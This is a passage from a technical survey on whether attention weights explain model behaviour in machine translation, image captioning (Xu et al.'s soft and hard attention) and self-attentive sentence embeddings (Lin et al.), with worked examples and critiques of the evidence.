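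Where the remaining weight went gives their view some support. For verbs, 16 percent of it went to adverbs and negations, and 9 percent each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the choice or form of a verb. But punctuation received 14 percent for verbs, 16 percent for nouns and 28 percent for conjunctions, and it is hard to see how a comma or full stop would help to choose a noun.

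### Weight on the full stop in Transformers

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a Transformer to translate German into English on 1.9 million sentence pairs. Its encoder and decoder had six layers each, and every decoder layer used four heads, or separate sets of weights, to attend to the source sentence. When they averaged the heads of the best layer and used the largest weight to align words, the alignment error rate was 0.477, worse than that of Luong's recurrent models.

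Attention wrongly aligned many words with the final punctuation mark or the end marker of the source sentence, and these mistakes made up 60.6 percent of all errors. Each head multiplies its attention weights by "value" vectors, which it computes from the encoder's hidden states. One cause of the errors is that the network had learned to make the end marker's value vector almost zero. In one of five training runs from different random starts, it did this to the final punctuation mark instead.

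The decoder adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the vector it already has, which carries information from the words it has written so far. Suppose that vector is (1, 1), a source word has the value vector (2, 0) and the end marker has (0, 0). With a weight of 0.9 on the source word and 0.1 on the marker, the result is

(1, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (2.8, 1)

Reversing the weights gives (1.2, 1), which is close to what the decoder had before. The weights must add up to one, so a head cannot turn off, but it can get nearly the same effect by putting its weight on a vector that contributes nothing.

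Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked this interpretation by adding a little random noise to the source words' vectors and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. They then did the same with the English words already generated. In a sentence beginning "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English words before it, especially "ladies". The word "for" after "thanking" also depended heavily on the preceding English words. In both cases most of the attention went to the closing tokens. The first piece of the name "Burtone", which could not be predicted from the English context, depended almost entirely on the source.

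Over the whole test set, 49 percent of prepositions and postpositions had more than half their weight on the closing tokens, compared with 7 percent of numbers. The figure was 24 percent for nouns, 9 percent for determiners and 4.5 percent for auxiliary verbs, so the pattern only partly fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's interpretation of it as a difference between function words and content words.

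An attention weight can therefore describe the model's computation even when it fails as a word alignment. The large weight on the end marker correctly indicates that little is coming from the source at that step, but a reader can tell this only by checking the value vectors. From the weights alone, a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the full stop was important. The paper's title says that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", but this holds only when the weights are read together with the vectors they multiply.

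Apart from those on the closing tokens, the attention weights partly matched the word alignments. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the closing tokens' weights to zero and took the largest remaining weight, the alignment error rate fell from 0.477 to 0.393.

### Training and extracting better alignments

Other researchers wanted the alignments themselves and changed the training to get them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, began from the observation that a Chinese-to-English model and an English-to-Chinese model make different alignment mistakes on the same pair of sentences. They trained the two together to maximize

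log P(English | Chinese) + log P(Chinese | English) − λ × disagreement

where λ sets how much agreement counts. They tried three measures of disagreement. The squared difference between the two models' weights is zero when both give a word pair 0.9, but also when both give it 0.2, so it does not reward confidence. The measure that worked best multiplies the two weights, which gives 0.81 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, adds up the products over all word pairs and takes the negative logarithm.

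On 450 hand-aligned sentence pairs, joint training lowered the alignment error rate from 0.546 to 0.475 for Chinese to English and from 0.525 to 0.467 for English to Chinese. Conventional aligners reached about 0.30. Translation also improved, for example from 23.6 to 25.6 BLEU on the 2008 Chinese–English test set. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to more accurate attention. Their other results suggest that accurate attention is not essential, because the separately trained Chinese–English model already beat the phrase-based system Moses on four of five test sets despite its error rate of 0.546.

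Training attention to match the links from a statistical aligner has had mixed effects on translation. Ghader and Monz think this is because the training helps with nouns but removes useful context for verbs. They cite an experiment in which it greatly improved translations of online shopping texts, which are full of unfamiliar product names, but made little or no improvement on other texts.

For Transformers, reading the weights one step later greatly improved the alignments. After the decoder produces "man", it takes that word as input for the next step, where the weights in its early layers tend to fall on "Mann". In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's comparison, reading the weights at this later step lowered the error rate from 0.477 to 0.298. The rate fell to 0.221 when they also set the weights on the closing tokens to zero and gave more influence to the heads that most affected the output.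 According to Li's survey, Chen and colleagues reached 0.179 in 2020 with another version of the later reading, which was the first method of extracting alignments from attention to beat GIZA++.

These more accurate alignments explain the translation less well, because the network computes them after it has produced "man", while predicting the next word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore used the less accurate weights from the earlier step to study how the model makes its predictions.

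Weights from a layer added to the network raise a similar problem. They describe that layer's prediction, and the original decoder may have reached the same word in another way. In 2019, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero put an extra attention layer on top of the decoder and made it predict each word from the source context alone, which gave an error rate of 0.212. Garg and colleagues, in the same year, trained one attention head to copy alignments from GIZA++ and reached 0.160.

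### Aligners and language models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent word-alignment programs don't use attention weights. In *TransAlign*, Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) describe the alignments from the decoder's attention to the source as poor, and use only the encoder of a multilingual translation model. They run each sentence through the encoder separately, take the dot product of every pair of word vectors across the two sentences, and apply the softmax in each direction. They link two words if the pair's value passes a threshold in both directions. Without training on alignments, this method had error rates of 0.177 for English–German and 0.068 for English–French. *OmniAlign* (2026) also extracts links from dot products between word vectors. The resulting tables look like attention maps, but they measure similarity between the words of two finished sentences and are not used to produce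 either one.

Most language models have no separate encoder. The instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and each head distributes its weight over all of it. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that in every model studied, a small fraction of the heads link each translated word to its source word. Largely the same heads do this for different language pairs. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

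That is stronger evidence than an error rate because it comes from changing the model. It shows that the heads matter to translation in general, but not whether the largest weight explains the choice of a particular word. Other important heads would fail an alignment test. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that concentrate on the name of a language or on a colon in the prompt, and *Translation Heads* (2026) identifies heads that mainly determine which language the model writes in.

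Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, used the alignment heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The language model Gemma-4 drafts a few words ahead. The system accepts them one at a time and stops when a word's largest attention weight on the source falls beyond what the speaker has said so far. To choose the heads, they had another language model, GPT-5-mini, link the words of sample translations, and for each language pair they kept the eight heads that best matched those links.

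On separate test examples, the largest source weight in these eight heads fell on the right word 90 percent of the time for German, 92 percent for Italian and 93 percent for Chinese. Using all 336 heads lowered this to 66 to 68 percent. These are success rates rather than alignment error rates, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures. In a German test of the whole system, using all the heads instead of eight barely changed translation quality and added about a tenth of a second of delay.

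In a set of 78 sample prompts, the source words received only 17 percent of the attention weight, and 81 percent went to the instructions and other parts of the prompt, including the translation already accepted. To recover the alignment, Fuxa and Macháček had to select the heads in advance and compare only the weights on the source sentence.

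## Xu et al.: attention over image regions for captioning

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied attention to photographs instead of sentences. Their network writes a one-sentence caption for an image. Cho and Bengio were co-authors, and the design closely follows RNNsearch, with regions of the photograph in place of source words.

Most neural captioning models of the time reduced the image to a single vector, the output of the top layer of an image-recognition network. Xu and colleagues thought this could lose details needed for a richer caption, much as Bahdanau and colleagues had thought the fixed-length sentence vector was a bottleneck.

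### From a photograph to 196 vectors

The encoder is a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in 2015. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Xu and colleagues used Oxford's 19-layer VGG network, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and did not train it further.

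Xu et al. scaled each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels and kept a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the center, so nothing outside that square can affect the caption. Four pooling steps inside VGG each halve the width and height, reducing the 224 positions per side to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. This leaves a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, one per filter.

The decoder receives the grid as a list of 196 vectors, a₁ to a₁₉₆. Each vector corresponds to one region of the photograph, and they serve the same purpose as the encoder's hidden states in RNNsearch. Xu and colleagues used the output of an earlier VGG layer because the last layers would merge the grid into one vector and lose the positions.

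### Writing the caption

An LSTM writes the caption word by word. Before word t, a small feedforward network like the one in RNNsearch scores every region from the region's vector and the LSTM's previous hidden state, and the softmax turns the 196 scores into weights αₜᵢ. The score of region i is

eₜᵢ = f(aᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

The network builds a context vector zₜ from the regions and these weights, and feeds it to the LSTM together with the previous word. An output layer then assigns a probability to each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary.

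Xu and colleagues write that the image regions the network attends to next depend on the words it has already produced. But as in RNNsearch, the most recent word cannot affect the next attention weights.

The LSTM also gets information about the photograph without using the attention weights. Two small networks compute the LSTM's starting state and memory from the unweighted average of all 196 vectors, so it begins with a summary of the whole scene.

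### Averaging the regions or sampling one

Xu and colleagues built two versions of the model, which differ in how they get from the weights to the context vector. Suppose there are three regions, shrink their vectors to the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, and let the weights be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Soft attention, the kind in RNNsearch, passes on the weighted average:

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.5

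Hard attention uses the weights as probabilities to draw one region. In 70 percent of draws it passes on the value 10, in 20 percent the value 0, and in 10 percent the value 5. The mean over many draws is 7.5, although each draw gives only 10, 0 or 5.

A weight therefore means something different in each version. Xu and colleagues describe it as the relative importance of a region in the blend for soft attention, and as the probability that the region is "the right place to focus" for hard attention. Hard attention supports a firmer claim about an individual word, because the context vector comes from one region and the other 195 contribute nothing to it.

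*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced hard attention to save computation. Its network never receives a whole image at full resolution. At each step, it takes a glimpse of a small patch, which can be sharp in the middle and coarser further out, then updates its hidden state and samples a position for the next glimpse. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, six glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels gave an error rate of 1.29 percent, compared with 1.35 percent for an ordinary network that received the entire digit. The captioning model gives up most of this saving because VGG processes the full square image before the decoder samples any region.

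As the translation case showed, a prediction from an average generally differs from an average of predictions. Xu and colleagues argued that soft attention is still a good approximation to the probabilistic model behind hard attention. With a softmax at the output, they reasoned, predicting from the average vector comes close to taking a geometric mean of the separate predictions, which in turn approximates the ordinary mean.

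The accuracy of the second approximation depends on how much the regions' predictions differ. Suppose two regions have equal weight and the vocabulary has two words. If the correct word has probability 0.9 under one region and 0.5 under the other, the ordinary mean is 0.70 and the normalized geometric mean is 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.1, the means are 0.55 and 0.77. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* proves that the curvature of the prediction, as a function of the weights, limits the gap between the soft and probabilistic models, and that the gap disappears when all the weight is on one region.

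### Training hard attention

Backpropagation cannot adjust the scores through a random draw. Xu and colleagues therefore needed another way to train them, starting from the quantity they would ideally maximize, the log-probability of the human caption y given the image vectors a. It adds up every sequence s of regions that the network might draw, one region per word:

log p(y | a) = log Σₛ p(s | a) p(y | s, a)

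A ten-word caption has 196¹⁰ such sequences, more than 10²², so nobody can compute the sum. They maximized a lower bound instead, which moves the logarithm inside:

L = Σₛ p(s | a) log p(y | s, a) ≤ log p(y | a)

Suppose the caption is one word, and the correct word has probability 0.8 given the first of the three regions above, 0.1 given the second and 0.4 given the third. Its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.62, and the logarithm of that is −0.48. The bound is 0.7 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.1 + 0.1 × log 0.4 = −0.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.49.

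Let W stand for the network's learned numbers and R(s) for log p(y | s, a), the log-probability of the caption given one sequence of regions. The gradient of the bound is

∂L/∂W = Σₛ p(s | a) [∂R(s)/∂W + R(s) × ∂log p(s | a)/∂W]

The first term in the brackets improves the wording for a given choice of regions, and the second changes how probable that choice is. The sum still covers all the sequences, but it is an average weighted by the network's own probabilities, so sequences sampled from those probabilities give an unbiased estimate of it.

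This is equivalent to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that Mnih and colleagues had also used. The network makes a choice and receives a reward, here R(s), and training makes that choice more or less probable depending on the reward.

Such estimates are very noisy. The reward is also never positive, so by itself the rule would push down every region the network tried, only by different amounts. Xu and colleagues subtracted a baseline b, a moving average of earlier rewards that they updated after each batch k of training examples:

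bₖ = 0.9 × bₖ₋₁ + 0.1 × R(sₖ)

Suppose the baseline is −0.90. Drawing the first region gives log 0.8 = −0.22, which is 0.68 above the baseline, so training makes that region more probable. Drawing the second gives log 0.1 = −2.30, which is 1.40 below, so training makes it less probable. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the draw reduces the noise without changing the average direction of training.

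They also added the gradient of the entropy, H = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is larger for more even weights. It is 0.80 for weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 1.10 for three equal weights. The complete update for one sampled sequence is

∂R(s)/∂W + λᵣ (R(s) − b) × ∂log p(s | a)/∂W + λₑ × ∂H/∂W

where λᵣ and λₑ set the strength of the last two terms. Xu and colleagues introduced the entropy term to reduce the noise further. It presumably also keeps the network from settling on a few regions before it has tried the others.

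Xu et al. also replaced the sampled region with the weighted average for each image with probability one half, so the "hard" model did about half its training with soft attention. This may have helped a good deal, since the model chooses among 196 regions, and Mnih and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had difficulty learning to choose among more than 25 fixed positions.

Two of Xu's co-authors, Ba and Salakhutdinov, soon worked on a better training method. In *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015), they and their colleagues point out that the lower bound averages logarithms, so the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as the difference between 0.4 and 0.8. Early in training, 0.01 and 0.02 may both just mean that the glimpse missed the relevant part of the image. Their method uses a tighter bound and adds a second network, which is given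 the correct answer during training and proposes where to look.

### The coverage penalty and the gate

The soft version trains by ordinary backpropagation, but Xu and colleagues made two additions that affect how to read its weights. One is a penalty. The weights sum to one at each word, but nothing fixes how much weight a region collects over the whole caption, so the decoder could ignore parts of the photograph. They trained the model to minimize

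−log p(y | a) + λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²

Xu et al. describe a "doubly stochastic" form of attention, in which the weights for each word sum to one across the regions and training encourages the weights for each region to sum to one across the words.

No ordinary caption can meet that target. Ten words have a total weight of 10 to distribute among 196 regions, or about 0.05 per region. Write Sᵢ for the total weight of region i, and the penalty for a ten-word caption (leaving out λ) becomes

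Σᵢ (1 − Sᵢ)² = 196 − 20 + Σᵢ Sᵢ²

Only the last sum can change. It is 100 if one region gets all the weight and 0.51 if all the regions get the same total, so the penalty favors even coverage. Xu and colleagues found that it improved their scores and made the captions more descriptive. But some of the weight on a patch of wall or sky may be there because training penalized the model for ignoring any region, regardless of what the patch contributes to the caption.

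Their other addition is a gate, a single number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the previous hidden state and multiplies into the context vector:

zₜ = βₜ (αₜ₁a₁ + αₜ₂a₂ + … + αₜ,₁₉₆a₁₉₆)

In the earlier example, a gate of 0.9 turns the average of 7.5 into 6.75, and a gate of 0.1 turns it into 0.75. A low gate lets the decoder rely less on the photograph for words it can predict from the preceding ones, such as "of" in "a body of water". The Transformer heads that Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied get a similar effect by putting their attention weight on an end marker whose value vector is close to zero.

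Xu and colleagues observed that the gate is larger when the decoder is describing an object. But their maps show only the weights α, so the map for a word with a gate of 0.1 can look as definite as one for a word with a gate of 0.9.

### Results and the missing comparison

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on Flickr8k, Flickr30k and the larger COCO, three collections of photographs with five human captions per image. They reported BLEU, without the brevity penalty, and METEOR, which also measures overlap with the human captions but gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

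| System | Flickr8k, BLEU-4 | Flickr30k, BLEU-4 | COCO, BLEU-4 | COCO, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's captioner (ensemble, no attention) | not reported | 18.3 | 24.6 | not reported |
| Log-bilinear model (no attention) | 17.7 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 20.03 |
| Soft attention | 19.5 | 19.1 | 24.3 | 23.90 |
| Hard attention | 21.3 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 23.04 |

Both versions outperform the competing models on the Flickr collections. On COCO, the BLEU-4 differences are small. Soft attention ties with the log-bilinear model, an earlier captioner, and scores slightly below Google's ensemble, which combines several networks and used a different split of the data. The lead in METEOR is much clearer.

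Hard attention has the best BLEU-4 score on all three datasets. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* reports that hard attention generally does worse than soft attention and lists this captioner among the exceptions.

The paper has no result for the same network without attention. Its comparisons are all with other groups' systems, which also differ in the decoder, the image features and the training, so the table can't show how much attention contributed. Xu and colleagues speculated that the METEOR gain was connected to their regularization techniques, such as the coverage penalty, and to their use of lower-level image features.

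In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) ran the kind of comparison missing from Xu et al., removing one component at a time from a newer captioner. They scored the captions with CIDEr, another measure of similarity to human captions, and counted how many mentioned an object that was not in the picture.

| Version of the captioner | CIDEr | Captions with an absent object |
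|---|---|---|
| Attention over the regions | 103.4 | 10.8% |
| Plain average of the regions | 99.7 | 14.2% |
| No separate region features | 81.3 | 25.7% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 22.1 CIDEr points. The region features account for 18.4 of those points and attention for only 3.7. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of attention-based captioners comes from access to the spatial features. Attention still reduced the invented objects by about a quarter. These results may not carry over exactly to the 2015 model, but they make it risky to credit attention with that model's scores, and riskier still to treat the scores as evidence that the weights pick out the right regions.

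### How the maps are drawn

To draw the map for a word, Xu and colleagues enlarge the 14-by-14 grid of weights by a factor of 16, back to 224 by 224 pixels. They blur the result with a Gaussian filter and lay it over the photograph so that regions with more weight look whiter. They call the pictures "rough visualizations".

The map is made from 196 attention weights, one for each 16-by-16-pixel square of the image. Any finer detail comes from enlarging and blurring the map. A bird's wingtip and the water in the same square share one weight, even if the soft edge of a white patch seems to follow the bird's outline.

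Xu and colleagues meant the blur to imitate the way each of the 196 vectors draws on a much larger area than its own cell. Because of VGG's successive filters and pooling steps, a vector in the last 14-by-14 layer can depend on a window 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel square itself. Pixels near the middle of the window usually have the most influence, but the windows of neighboring cells are offset by only 16 pixels, so they overlap almost entirely.

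A white patch over the bird therefore means that the context vector drew mainly on vectors centered there. These vectors can also contain information about the water around the bird, just as a BiLSTM's hidden state for one word contains information about the other words. Showing that the bird's own pixels mattered would require a different experiment, such as painting over them and rerunning the model.

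### Reading correct and mistaken captions

Xu and colleagues conclude from their attention maps that the learned alignments "agree very strongly with human intuition". They support this with pictures in which the weight falls on the right object, and with more pictures in a supplement. They did not measure the agreement. They also did not report choosing the pictures at random, as Bahdanau and colleagues had for three of their four examples. Their evidence is about whether the maps seem plausible to people, and later researchers compared similar maps with where people look.

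Xu et al. also proposed using the maps to find out why a caption is wrong. One of their figures shows mistaken captions with their attention maps, including one about a woman holding a clock and another about a man wearing "a hat and a hat". They write that such pictures give an intuition as to why the mistakes occurred. For example, if the weight for "clock" lies on some other round object, a reader would naturally suppose that the model mistook that object for a clock.

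That explanation may be right, but the map cannot rule out another one. The decoder also learns which words tend to follow each other, so it can name an object based on the preceding words rather than the image. The weights for that word must still add up to one, so the map will have a bright area somewhere, and readers will tend to look for a resemblance to the object there.

To tell the two causes apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model would have made the captioner's mistake. One captioner described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Overall, the captioners that mentioned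 more objects that weren't there tended to make mistakes more like the language model's.

Links between words and regions can also form without any attention layer. Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, used a captioner whose LSTM encoder reads the image regions one after another and passes a single vector to the decoder. To draw a map for a word, they gave the trained network one region at a time and recorded how probable the word was from that region alone:

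loss for region i = log(1 / probability of the word given only region i)

Regions with lower loss appear brighter in the map. They tested the maps on Flickr30k photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the things mentioned in the captions. On average, 47.3 percent of the map's total fell inside the correct box, compared with the 38.7 percent they cite for the soft attention of Xu and colleagues and about 32 percent for a uniform map. Their model's captions were about as good as those from soft attention, with a METEOR score of 18.3 against 18.5.

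By this measure, soft attention did only modestly better than an even map. The advantage of the other method is harder to interpret, because Ramanishka and colleagues used a newer image network, which may have supplied better features. Their maps were not very precise either. The brightest point fell inside the correct box 50.1 percent of the time, while always pointing at the center of the photograph would have scored 49.2 percent. The method is also open to the same objection as deleting words from a sentence, because a single region is unusual input for a network trained on whole images.

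### From grid cells to detected objects

A grid divides a picture without regard to its content, so a cell may cut a face in half or cover parts of two objects. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, describe the choice of grid size as an unwinnable trade-off between coarse and fine detail. In their experiments on answering questions about images, attention over a 7-by-7 grid gave 59.4 percent accuracy and a 14-by-14 grid gave 57.9 percent. Averaging the whole image without attention gave 56.3 percent.

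They replaced the grid with the output of an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it recognizes. The detector produces up to 100 overlapping boxes of different sizes for each photograph, and they averaged its features inside each box into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Soft attention with additive scores then weights the boxes as it would weight grid cells.

Replacing a 10-by-10 grid with detected objects in the same captioning network raised BLEU-4 from 33.4 to 36.2 and CIDEr from 105.4 to 113.5. Accuracy on the question-answering task rose to 63.2 percent. Part of this gain may come from better features, since the detector also trained on about 98,000 images with detailed labels for objects and their attributes, while the network behind the grid trained only on ImageNet.

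The maps also became easier to read. For the caption "Two men playing frisbee in a dark field", the weights for "playing" pick out tight boxes around the frisbee and a player's mouthguard, and those for "dark" a large box of night sky. Anderson and colleagues say their approach makes the weights easier to interpret, but their evidence, like that of Xu and colleagues, consists of examples. A sharp box around a frisbee looks more like a reason than a blurred patch does, even if the model relies on it no more. Their captioner also receives the unweighted average of all the boxes at every word, so information about an object can reach the caption even when its attention weight is close to zero.

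Xu and colleagues considered the grid an advantage because it let their model attend to regions that are not objects. *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025), a survey, raises the same issue for object-based attention, namely whether a model also needs to attend to mountains, trees and sky. Anderson and colleagues had partly dealt with this by keeping labels such as "sky" and "grass" when they trained the detector.

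Their model won the 2017 Visual Question Answering Challenge, and *Pythia v0.1* (2018) describes the 2018 winner, which built on that model. A captioning tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, still uses a grid, taking its design from Xu and colleagues but replacing the LSTM with a two-layer Transformer.

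## Lin et al.: self-attention for sentence embeddings

In RNNsearch and the captioning model, the attention weights depend on the decoder's state, which changes with every word the network writes. A network that predicts the star rating of a review reads one text and gives one answer, so it has no decoder state to score the words against. Such networks usually summarized the text by its last hidden state or by pooling, which combines all the hidden states by a fixed rule. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling keeps the largest value of each component across all the words.

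In *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed rule with attention. The network had no decoder state to use as a query, so it learned one during training and applied it to every text.

### Thirty weighted averages of one text

The encoder is a BiLSTM with 300 units in each direction, so each of the n words has a hidden state of 600 numbers. Stacked on top of each other, these states form the matrix H. Two equations produce the attention weights A and the embedding M:

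A = softmax(Wₛ₂ tanh(Wₛ₁Hᵀ))

M = AH

| Matrix | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| H | n × 600 | one hidden state per word |
| Wₛ₁ | 350 × 600 | learned |
| Wₛ₂ | 30 × 350 | learned, one query per row |
| A | 30 × n | 30 sets of attention weights |
| M | 30 × 600 | 30 weighted averages |

The sizes are from the tweet and review experiments. For a single row of A, the score of word j before the softmax is w · tanh(Wₛ₁hⱼ), where w is the corresponding row of Wₛ₂. This is the additive score of Bahdanau and colleagues without the term for the decoder's state. The vector w is fixed after training, but the weights differ from text to text because the hidden states do. The softmax normalizes the scores within each row, so each row of A sums to one.

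Lin and colleagues used several rows of weights because they expected one weighted average to concentrate on one component of the meaning, such as a group of related words. A long sentence may have several components, such as two clauses joined by "and". Suppose three words have the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the two rows of weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The first row gives the average (0.8, 0.3) and the second gives (0.8, 0.9), and the classifier receives both. The embedding has the same size for a tweet as for a long review.

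### A penalty on repetition and spread

Nothing in these equations stops all 30 rows from learning the same weights. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the squared double bars (the squared Frobenius norm) mean that we square every entry and add up the results. Each off-diagonal entry of AAᵀ is the sum of the word-by-word products of two rows, so it is zero only when no word has weight in both rows. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one row's squared weights, which reaches 1 only when the row puts all its weight on a single word.

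With two rows and three words, the penalty takes these values:

| First row | Second row | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.11 |
| (½, ½, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.25 |

In the first case every entry of AAᵀ is 1. Subtracting I leaves two ones off the diagonal, and their squares add up to 2. For the two uniform rows every entry of AAᵀ is ⅓, so subtracting I leaves two entries of −⅔ and two of ⅓, and their squares add up to 10/9. The last case shows that spreading is penalized even when the rows don't overlap at all.

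The balance shifts with 30 rows, because there are many more pairs of rows than rows. The penalty is 870 if all 30 rows put their whole weight on the same word, but 29 if they all spread it evenly over a 30-word text.

Lin and colleagues first considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. They found it unstable in training, and it would not have encouraged each row to concentrate its weight on a few words, which they also wanted. The penalty they chose instead pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the coverage penalty of Xu and colleagues, which favored an even spread over the photograph. In both models, the penalty partly shapes the attention maps, so a row of A that singles out two words may do so because training penalized the network for using more.

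### Results on reviews, tweets and sentence pairs

Lin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. The first was to predict the star rating, from one to five, of a Yelp review, after training on 500,000 reviews. The second was to predict which of five age groups a tweet's author belonged to. The third used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, and the model had to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

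| Model | Yelp | Age |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with max pooling | 61.99% | 77.40% |
| Convolutional network with max pooling | 62.05% | 78.15% |
| Self-attention, 30 rows, with penalty | 64.21% | 80.45% |
| Self-attention, 30 rows, no penalty | 61.74% | 79.27% |

On SNLI the model reached 84.4 percent accuracy. The best earlier system that encodes the two sentences separately scored 84.6, and the others in the comparison scored 83.4 or less.

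The Yelp test set has only 2,000 reviews, so an accuracy of 64 percent has a margin of error of about two points. Without the penalty, the Yelp score falls below both baselines, which means attention alone brought no gain on that task, though it did on the tweets. The penalty made little difference on SNLI.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of rows from 1 to 30 on the tweets and on SNLI. With one row, the model did about as well as competing models that represent a sentence by a single vector. It did better with 10 to 30 rows, and results were similar across that range.

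They took this as support for having several rows, but more rows also make the embedding bigger. Thirty rows of 600 numbers come to 18,000, compared with 600 for the max-pooled BiLSTM. The number of weights in the next layer grows in proportion. In the Yelp model, that layer has 3,000 units and so 54 million weights, but it would have 1.8 million with a 600-number embedding. Because the compared models differ in size, we can't use the table to separate the benefit of attention from that of a larger network.

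In an appendix, Lin and colleagues removed most of the connections into that layer. On Yelp, this left 2.7 million weights and accuracy barely fell, to 63.86 percent, which suggests that the huge layer was not the source of the gain there. On the tweets, it left 0.8 million weights and accuracy fell to 77.32 percent, slightly below the plain BiLSTM.

Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018) report the other result in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, using the same splits of the Yelp and age data. Their BiLSTM with max pooling and no attention scored 65.00 percent on Yelp and 82.30 percent on the tweets, beating the self-attention model on both. It had the same 300 units per direction, but it used richer word vectors, built partly from the letters of each word, and a different training algorithm. For SNLI, they list another group's max-pooled BiLSTM with a 4,096-number embedding,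 which reached 84.5 percent. So the original baselines were weak, and the accuracy figures give little reason to think that the attention weights found something that fixed pooling misses.

### Maps of tweets and reviews

Lin and colleagues present interpretability as a side effect of the design. They write that interpreting the embedding "becomes very easy and explicit", and they draw two kinds of map. One shades the words separately for each row of A, according to that row's weights. The other adds up all 30 rows and rescales the total to sum to one, which is meant to show overall what the embedding includes and leaves out.

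They drew both kinds of map for one tweet, chosen at random. In the model trained without the penalty, many rows were similar and much of the total weight was on the word "it", which Lin and colleagues considered barely relevant to the author's age. With the penalty, the rows varied more and the total weight was concentrated on "mail-replies spam". This second result is more plausible. But the model without the penalty was only 1.2 points less accurate on the tweets, so if "it" drew that much weight in general, accuracy can't have suffered much. One possible reason is that the BiLSTM's hidden state at "it" contains information about the neighboring words.

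For Yelp, Lin et al. showed summed attention maps of five one-star and five five-star reviews. They picked these at random, but only from reviews where the model's prediction had a probability above 0.8. They report that in the short reviews the model captures all the key factors behind the extreme score. In longer ones it misses some. For example, one five-star review has most of its weight on "so much fun" and little on "highly recommend" or "amazing food".

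The selection makes the maps look better than a fair sample would. Extreme reviews that the model classifies with confidence tend to be full of words like "disgusting" and "incredible", so the model can put weight on many different words and still produce a sensible-looking map. Readers are most likely to want an explanation for a lukewarm three-star review or for one of the more than a third of test reviews that the model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues also judged the maps by whether the highlighted words seemed to them to indicate the sentiment, which measures plausibility.

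The summed map can also overstate a word's importance to the classifier. The layer after the embedding has separate weights for each of the 30 rows, and training can leave some of them with little or no effect on the output. If 20 rows concentrated on "it" and the classifier used only the other ten, "it" would still be the darkest word in the summed map. Lin and colleagues fairly describe the map as a view of what the embedding contains, but the classifier may not have used all of it.

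### Hierarchical attention networks

A year earlier, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, had used a learned query for whole documents. Their network reads each sentence with a bidirectional recurrent network and takes a weighted average of the words' hidden states to get one vector per sentence. A second recurrent network reads the sentence vectors in order, and a second attention layer averages its hidden states into one vector for the document.

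The scoring formula is nearly the same as that of Lin and colleagues with one row:

score of word j = q · tanh(Whⱼ + b)

Yang and colleagues describe the learned vector q as a fixed query that stands for the question "what is the informative word". The sentence level has its own learned query.

Yang et al.'s experiment isolates the effect of attention much better than Lin et al.'s. They trained the same hierarchical network with mean pooling, max pooling and attention, and all three versions pass a vector of the same size to the classifier. The attention version reduces to mean pooling when its queries are all zeros.

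| Dataset | Mean pooling | Max pooling | Attention |
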